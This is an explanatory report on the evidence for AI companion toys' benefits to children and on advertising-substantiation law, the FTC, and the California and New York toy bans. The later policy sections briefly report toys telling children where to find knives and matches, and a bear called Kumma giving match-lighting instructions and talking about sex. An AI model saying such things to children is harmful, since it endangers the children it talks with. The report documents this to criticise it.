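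Gabbo, a toy sold as a friend, was often a poor playmate. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Spichak adds that when a child told the toy it was time to sleep, it said it did not sleep. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, which made it hard for the child, parent and toy to play together. These failures are important because pretend play and play with other people are two of the main ways young children develop.

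The toy also responded poorly when children expressed feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Children still hugged and kissed the toy, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might simply reflect vivid imaginations.

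*A super-duper awesome pet*, a preprint apparently from the same project, adds that the children wanted to include other people in their play. That is mildly reassuring about the concern that the toy could displace time with others. It also means that Gabbo's trouble with more than one speaker interfered with how the children wanted to play.

These observations show that the failures happen, but not how often. The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch closely, and 14 children are too few to estimate a rate. The observations also can't show how Gabbo affects development, because no comparison group played with an ordinary soft toy, nobody tested language or social skills before and after, and the children did not live with the toy. Curio could have fixed some of the faults since then, or a new model could have introduced others.

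The project's evidence for benefits consists of opinions. Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help with communication. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a preprint about the views of people who work in early years education, reports that participants saw a possible role for toys in language but thought friendship was inappropriate. These are informed guesses about what future toys might do. Yet a notice from a Cambridge research center, CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), states that the researchers found the toys "could support language and communication development". A toy maker could quote that line as if the benefit had been demonstrated.

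The Cambridge team also looked for earlier research on AI toys and early development and found seven studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys contained large language models. Only one of the toys in those studies, a reading robot called Luka, is on sale. Zhang and colleagues' total of 66 is much larger, presumably because they included many kinds of robots and children up to 18.

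In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a second group of researchers watched children play with a Curio toy. The study has much the same limits as the first, with a few children in short sessions and adults present throughout. The paper calls for studies that follow children for longer and in their homes. Both teams used toys from the same company, so a bondu or a Miko may behave differently.

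### Teenagers and chatbot companions

Recent work on teenagers describes how they use AI companions but doesn't test how the companions affect them. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users wrote that companions comforted them, recognized them and let them rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, companions taking the place of people, and trouble at school. These accounts may all be accurate, but posts can't show whether the same people would have been better off without a companion.

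*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help, the figure was 50%. The survey gives an idea of how common this feeling is, but the feeling is not evidence of a benefit. The children most likely to have it also have the most to gain or lose, which is a strong reason to include them in trials.

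The trials with adults can't substitute for trials with children, since a 13-year-old who is still learning how to make friends could respond better or worse than a university student.

### Which claims have support

The studies support some claims for some children, mostly narrower ones than makers advertise:

| Claim | Children | What the studies support | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: understands a story better | About 3 to 8 | Answering a device's questions about a story helps a child understand it | Moderate, for the story just read |
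| Learning: builds vocabulary | About 5 to 8 | Children sometimes learn words from a reading device | Weak |
| Emotional: calms a child | Children having operations | A robot can reduce anxiety for a short time | Weak to moderate |
| Emotional: eases loneliness | Children and teenagers at home | Users report comfort, but these studies did not test it | None yet |
| Developmental: improves social and emotional skills | Children with special needs | Robots in a companion role may help | Weak |
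| Developmental: improves social and emotional skills | Typically developing children | The average is near zero and very uncertain | None yet |

The first claim's rating is based on two randomized experiments in different countries that separated the effect of the questions from the effect of the reader. Both found that children benefited from a machine's questions. But each of the reading trials had fewer than 350 children, so none could reach the top two ESSA tiers by itself. The claim is also about reading devices, so it applies to a companion only if the companion reads and asks questions in a similar way. Children with weaker language skills may gain less.

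The rating for children with special needs could quickly rise or fall. The average of 0.454 is large enough to matter to a family, and its interval excludes zero, but the studies behind it have the weaknesses described above. A single well-run trial with a few hundred autistic children, blinded assessors and a follow-up with other people would be stronger evidence than many of the small studies now in the average.

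The evidence does not justify telling the parents of a typically developing five-year-old that a friend-like toy will improve her social skills, confidence or independence. It doesn't show that the toy will harm her either. Her parents would have better grounds for expecting a benefit from reading her a story and asking her questions about it.

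## What does the law require before a benefit is advertised?

An American company must have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it, a requirement known as substantiation. A company that tells parents its AI companion benefits children's development without having that evidence may be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces the requirement for toys, apps and robots, so Congress did not have to pass a new law to cover AI companions.

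### How substantiation works

The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. An objective claim counts as deceptive if the company had no "reasonable basis" for it when it made the claim. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that Pip fails to build vocabulary, only that its maker had no reasonable basis for saying it does. If the maker advertises in March without that basis, a favorable trial result in November doesn't undo the violation.

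Implied claims count as much as express ones. The FTC considers what a reasonable buyer would take from the whole advertisement, including the pictures, the testimonials and the product's name. A photograph of the fox next to a school report full of top marks implies that the fox helps children do better at school, and a disclaimer in small print is unlikely to correct that impression.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim. The FTC also considers the type of product, how much buyers would benefit if the claim were true, how much harm it would do if false, how expensive testing is, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. If an ad states a level of evidence, such as "clinically proven", the company must have at least that level.

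For claims about health or mental abilities, the FTC generally asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This usually means research that qualified people conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their field accepts. In an order against a company, the FTC can define the phrase more strictly.

### The Jungle Rangers case

The closest precedent for AI companions is a children's computer game called Jungle Rangers. According to the FTC's January 2015 announcement of the case, the Texas company Focus Education sold the game as part of its "ifocus System" for $214.75 plus tax. Sales totaled about $4.5 million from 2012 to mid-2013, or roughly 21,000 systems at full price.

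The company advertised "scientifically proven memory and attention brain training exercises". It told parents that the game gave children the ability to focus, finish their homework and stay on task, and it implied on its website that these gains would be permanent. In an infomercial, children described getting better grades and "a lot more 100 percents", and parents, teachers and a child psychiatrist reported better behavior and schoolwork.

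The FTC charged that these claims, including the claim that the game helped children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), were false or unsubstantiated. It brought a separate charge over the words "scientifically proven". Testimonials were no defense, because a company that shows a child crediting a game for her grades is itself claiming that the game improves grades.

Focus Education settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. The FTC's final order bars the company from repeating the claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence. It requires the same evidence for claims that any other product improves children's cognitive abilities, behavior or academic performance, and it forbids the company from misrepresenting study results.

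*If You Don't Want to Headline an FTC Press Release…* (Kleeman, 2015), a column for the children's media industry, quotes the order's definition of that evidence. The order requires "human clinical testing of such product", which experts must be able to judge sufficient in light of all other relevant research. Qualified researchers must run the tests, which must be "randomized, double-blind, and adequately controlled". The company may do the testing itself, but it must give the FTC its data. As one alternative, the FTC accepts a peer-reviewed trial that the company did not conduct, control or sponsor.

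Two parts of that definition would cause trouble for the maker of a companion. The requirement to test "such product" rules out relying on studies of other robots, as Embodied did for Moxie, and makes it unclear whether a toy with a new language model is still the product that researchers tested. The test must also be double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the people assessing them know who got what. This is feasible for a computer game, because the comparison group can play a dummy version. Families could also receive one of two talking toy foxes without knowing which was being tested, but a family given a picture book would know it was in the comparison group.

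The order binds only Focus Education, and Kleeman notes that it was not yet clear how it would apply to other toy and media companies. He reads the strict definition as the FTC's usual standard for claims that a product changes how the body or brain works. He says a company still needs appropriate, controlled testing for a simpler promise, such as that a child will learn the alphabet.

The case also shows that this kind of enforcement is slow. The FTC announced its complaint about a year and a half after the sales period it described, and the announced terms include no fine or refund for the original advertisements. Only a later breach of the final order could bring a civil penalty, which was then up to $16,000 per violation.

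The FTC sought money from the maker of Your Baby Can Read, a set of videos, flash cards and books that cost about $200. The company claimed that the set could teach babies as young as nine months to read. In 2012 it agreed to a judgment of $185 million, equal to its sales since 2008, but the FTC suspended all but $500,000 because the company couldn't pay. That was too little to refund most of the parents who had believed the advertisements.

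### Applying the rule to Pip

Take five lines that Pip's maker might print on the box:

| Line on the box | How the law would probably treat it | What the maker needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "The most lovable fox in the forest" | Vague praise | Nothing |
| "Pip asks your child about new words" | A factual description of the product | Tests showing that Pip does this reliably |
| "Builds vocabulary" | A learning claim | A controlled trial that measures vocabulary |
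| "Supports emotional growth" | An implied developmental claim | A controlled trial that measures emotional skills without Pip |
| "Treats social anxiety" | A treatment claim | Clinical trials, and probably permission from the medical regulator |

Lawyers call vague praise puffery, and it needs no supporting evidence. Calling a fox lovable is an example, because parents don't expect a study of that and no study could settle it. Miko's "New Favorite Playmate" is probably puffery too. But the exception is narrow, and a line of praise no longer qualifies once it includes a measurable promise.

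Pip's maker can support "builds vocabulary" with its randomized school trial, which is much stronger evidence than Focus Education's testimonials. But the trial took place in one school, and families will use the toy at home. An expert would also consider the mixed vocabulary results from reading devices. The evidence is probably enough for a line that describes the trial, but it is weak support for "builds vocabulary" on its own, which promises any buyer a general gain. An ESSA badge wouldn't be decisive, because the FTC judges for itself what a claim requires.

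"Supports emotional growth" sounds more modest but is harder to defend. A parent will reasonably take it to mean that a child with Pip will get better at handling her feelings. The maker would need to show that change in the child's behavior when Pip isn't there. It can't rely on evidence from other products, because the studies of companion robots found an average effect near zero for typically developing children, so it should drop the line until it has run a trial.

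Kleeman advises companies to tell parents what they have put into a product and why, instead of what the child will get out of it. "Pip talks with children about feelings" would follow that advice, but it still has to be true. Gabbo responded poorly to a sad child, which shows that a maker could get even a description wrong.

Claims to treat a condition can also involve a second regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the maker's advertising is evidence of that intention. "Helps your child wind down at bedtime" is probably a general wellness claim, which the FDA mostly leaves alone when the product is low-risk. "Treats anxiety" would be evidence that the product is meant as a medical device. A game can meet the medical standard. In 2020 the FDA authorized EndeavorRx,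 a prescription video game, to improve attention in children aged 8 to 12 with ADHD, which is much the same benefit that Jungle Rangers had advertised in an infomercial.

### The FTC and AI companions

In 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI) to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, how they make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and what they tell parents in advertising about features, risks and intended users. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

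None of the seven companies is primarily a toy maker, and the announced questions are much more about harms than benefits. The replies could still help show whether the companies have any evidence on children. Parents have no way to find out, because substantiation law requires a company to have evidence but not to publish it.

In a letter of March 12, 2026, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the FTC to investigate toy sellers' claims. They quote sellers who promise "academic tutoring", better "creativity and critical thinking", and toys that help children "express feelings and build confidence". The senators call such claims "largely unsubstantiated" and therefore possibly unfair and deceptive. If the FTC finds deception, they want it to seek a preliminary injunction, which would stop the marketing while a case is under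 way. They also ask it to look into possible breaches of children's privacy law.

The senators had not seen the companies' private files, so they couldn't know whether any company has adequate evidence. But the published research supports their suspicion that none does, and a company with a good trial would have a strong reason to advertise it. The senators also accept that carefully designed uses of language models might help children learn, which is consistent with the results for reading devices.

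As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an AI toy's benefit claims. In October it sent subpoenas to two AI developers, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links these to concerns about the most advanced AI models, not to claims on toy packaging. State legislatures and a large retailer acted faster, and against the toys themselves.

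### Britain and the European Union

Britain's advertising code similarly requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence, before an advertisement appears, for any claim that consumers are likely to see as objective. Anyone can complain to the Advertising Standards Authority, which publishes its rulings and can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement but can't impose fines. Since April 2025 a separate regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. In the European Union, courts and regulators can require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims.

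Some British campaigners want stronger protection in schools. The 5Rights Foundation's *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025) describes proposed amendments to a schools bill for England that would require educational technology to be "effective, safe and do what it claims to do". A company can satisfy advertising law by saying nothing about benefits, but under these amendments it would need evidence that its product is effective even if it made no such claim. The proposal covered technology in schools, so it wouldn't apply to a companion used only at home. It might apply to some companions used in schools, since the foundation's audit of AI tools in education included Character.AI.

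The EU's new toy safety regulation will apply from August 2030. Before selling a toy, makers will have to assess its hazards, including, for digital toys, risks to children's mental health. Each toy will also need a digital passport with information about its compliance. These requirements do not include benefiting children, so a toy that teaches nothing could still pass every safety check. Consumer law would still govern the maker's claims.

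### The California and New York bans

California will ban making or selling any toy for children under 16 that includes a companion chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the text of the law, which the governor approved on September 10, 2026, and which expires on January 1, 2031. The law gives no start date, but ordinary California laws passed in September take effect the following January 1. That would be January 1, 2027, which fits the four-year pause described in a California Legislature analysis.

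The law's definition of a companion chatbot depends on meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, so a device that reads a picture book, asks a few questions and stops would probably fall outside it. The law also exempts smart speakers, as long as they don't sustain a relationship or tend to produce emotional responses, and video-game characters that talk only about the game. Most of the devices with the best evidence in the previous section could therefore stay on sale. Companion apps for phones could too, because the law defines a toy as a physical product.

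King (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbot toys* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on November 24. The amended bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect 90 days after becoming law, or on February 22, 2027 if the signed version kept that timing. It uses a federal definition of toys that covers products for children aged 12 or younger. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was injured.

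Neither state acted mainly because of benefit claims. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and talking explicitly. In the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill's author cited toys that told children where to find knives and matches. He also cited the death of a 14-year-old boy who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, although the chatbot was not a toy and the ban leaves such chatbots on sale.

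Amazon has since removed many of these toys. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, lists Miko and Curio among the brands that Fairplay says are gone. The article also quotes Amazon's statement that sellers of AI toys need advance approval and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Companions sold to adults remained available. Amazon also said it would not sell the toys in California once the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

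These rules restrict different things, and evidence that a toy helps children matters to only one of them:

| Rule | What it restricts | What the maker has to show | Would a good trial of benefits help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US advertising law | The claim | A reasonable basis, before advertising | Yes |
| California and New York bans | The product | Nothing, since no evidence lifts the ban early | No |
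| Amazon's approval rule | Sales on one website | That the toy meets its safety and privacy requirements | Probably not |
| EU toy safety regulation | The product | That the toy is safe | No |

Restricting a claim doesn't change the product. If the FTC made Pip's maker remove "builds vocabulary", children could still talk to the same fox for two hours a day. A Californian ban keeps Pip out of the state's shops, but it doesn't restrict claims made in other states or about other products. The maker could still sell the fox in Texas with the same unsupported words on the box, and a chatbot app could still promise Californian teenagers a cure for loneliness.

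### What a label could do

Labels are a milder option. The senators want marketing to state clearly that AI toys "cannot and do not replace human teaching and interaction". The English amendments would require a label wherever educational technology uses AI. The Cambridge researchers called for safety standards, and a mark on the box could show parents that a toy meets those standards.

A safety mark would help parents most with things they can't check in a shop, such as whether the toy stays appropriate after an hour of conversation. But parents who see an official-looking mark beside "supports emotional growth" may assume that someone tested that claim as well as the toy's safety. The simplest protection would be a second line on the label, reading "Benefits for children: not tested" until the maker has a trial to cite. Like any disclaimer, the warning that a toy can't replace people is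 weaker than a contrary claim on the same box, such as "your child's best friend."

### Who should have to prove what

The law already requires makers to prove the benefits they advertise. The dispute is over what they must prove to sell the toys at all. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the California law, wanted a pause on AI toys "until they are proven safe for kids". More than 150 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay for much the same in November 2026. Both wanted proof of safety rather than proof of benefit. Wooden blocks and ordinary teddy bears don't need a trial showing that they help children, and few people think they should.

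The main argument for putting the burden of proof on makers is that they have the conversation logs, the money and control over the design, whereas critics have to buy the toys and test them one at a time. Harm to a child's friendships or language could also take years to appear. If sales continue until critics prove harm, many children will already have had the toy.

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argues in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026) that researchers know very little about these toys and that a moratorium would leave them knowing just as little in 2031. He prefers public scrutiny. When testers at the consumer group PIRG reported that a teddy bear called Kumma gave instructions for lighting matches and talked about sex, its maker withdrew it and ran a safety audit.

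Hinduja makes a good point about research, and the wording of the laws strengthens it. California's has no exemption for research. Lending foxes to families for a trial may not count as selling or exchanging them, but New York's bill also bans distributing the toys, which could well include lending them. An earlier New York State Senate version at least required state officials to report on the toys, including how the toys make money, but the amended Assembly bill does not.

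However, years of open sales produced hardly any trials, so leaving the toys in shops doesn't supply the missing evidence either. The Kumma case also supports a different conclusion from Hinduja's. Scrutiny caught a fault in the bear only after it went on sale, and the fault was one that testers could find by talking to the toy. Talking to it could not have shown them whether children who own it play less with their friends.

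"Proven safe" is also a flawed standard, because even a large trial can miss rare harms. A workable rule has to state how much risk is acceptable, which depends partly on the benefit. Parents might accept a small risk from a robot that reliably helps autistic children get on with others, but they have much less reason to accept it from a toy that is merely fun, since an ordinary plush toy is fun too.

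Both bans end on a set date, whether or not any toy has met a safety standard. In California, a toy that passed an excellent safety trial in 2028 would still be banned until January 2031, when even untested toys could return to sale unless legislators had written new rules. Senator Padilla's office, in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, says the pause is meant to give lawmakers time to write them. The bans would be fairer, and would give makers a reason to run trials, if they allowed supervised research now and let a toy back on sale once independent testers found that it met a published safety standard. The maker could then sell the toy without evidence of a benefit, unless it wanted to advertise one.
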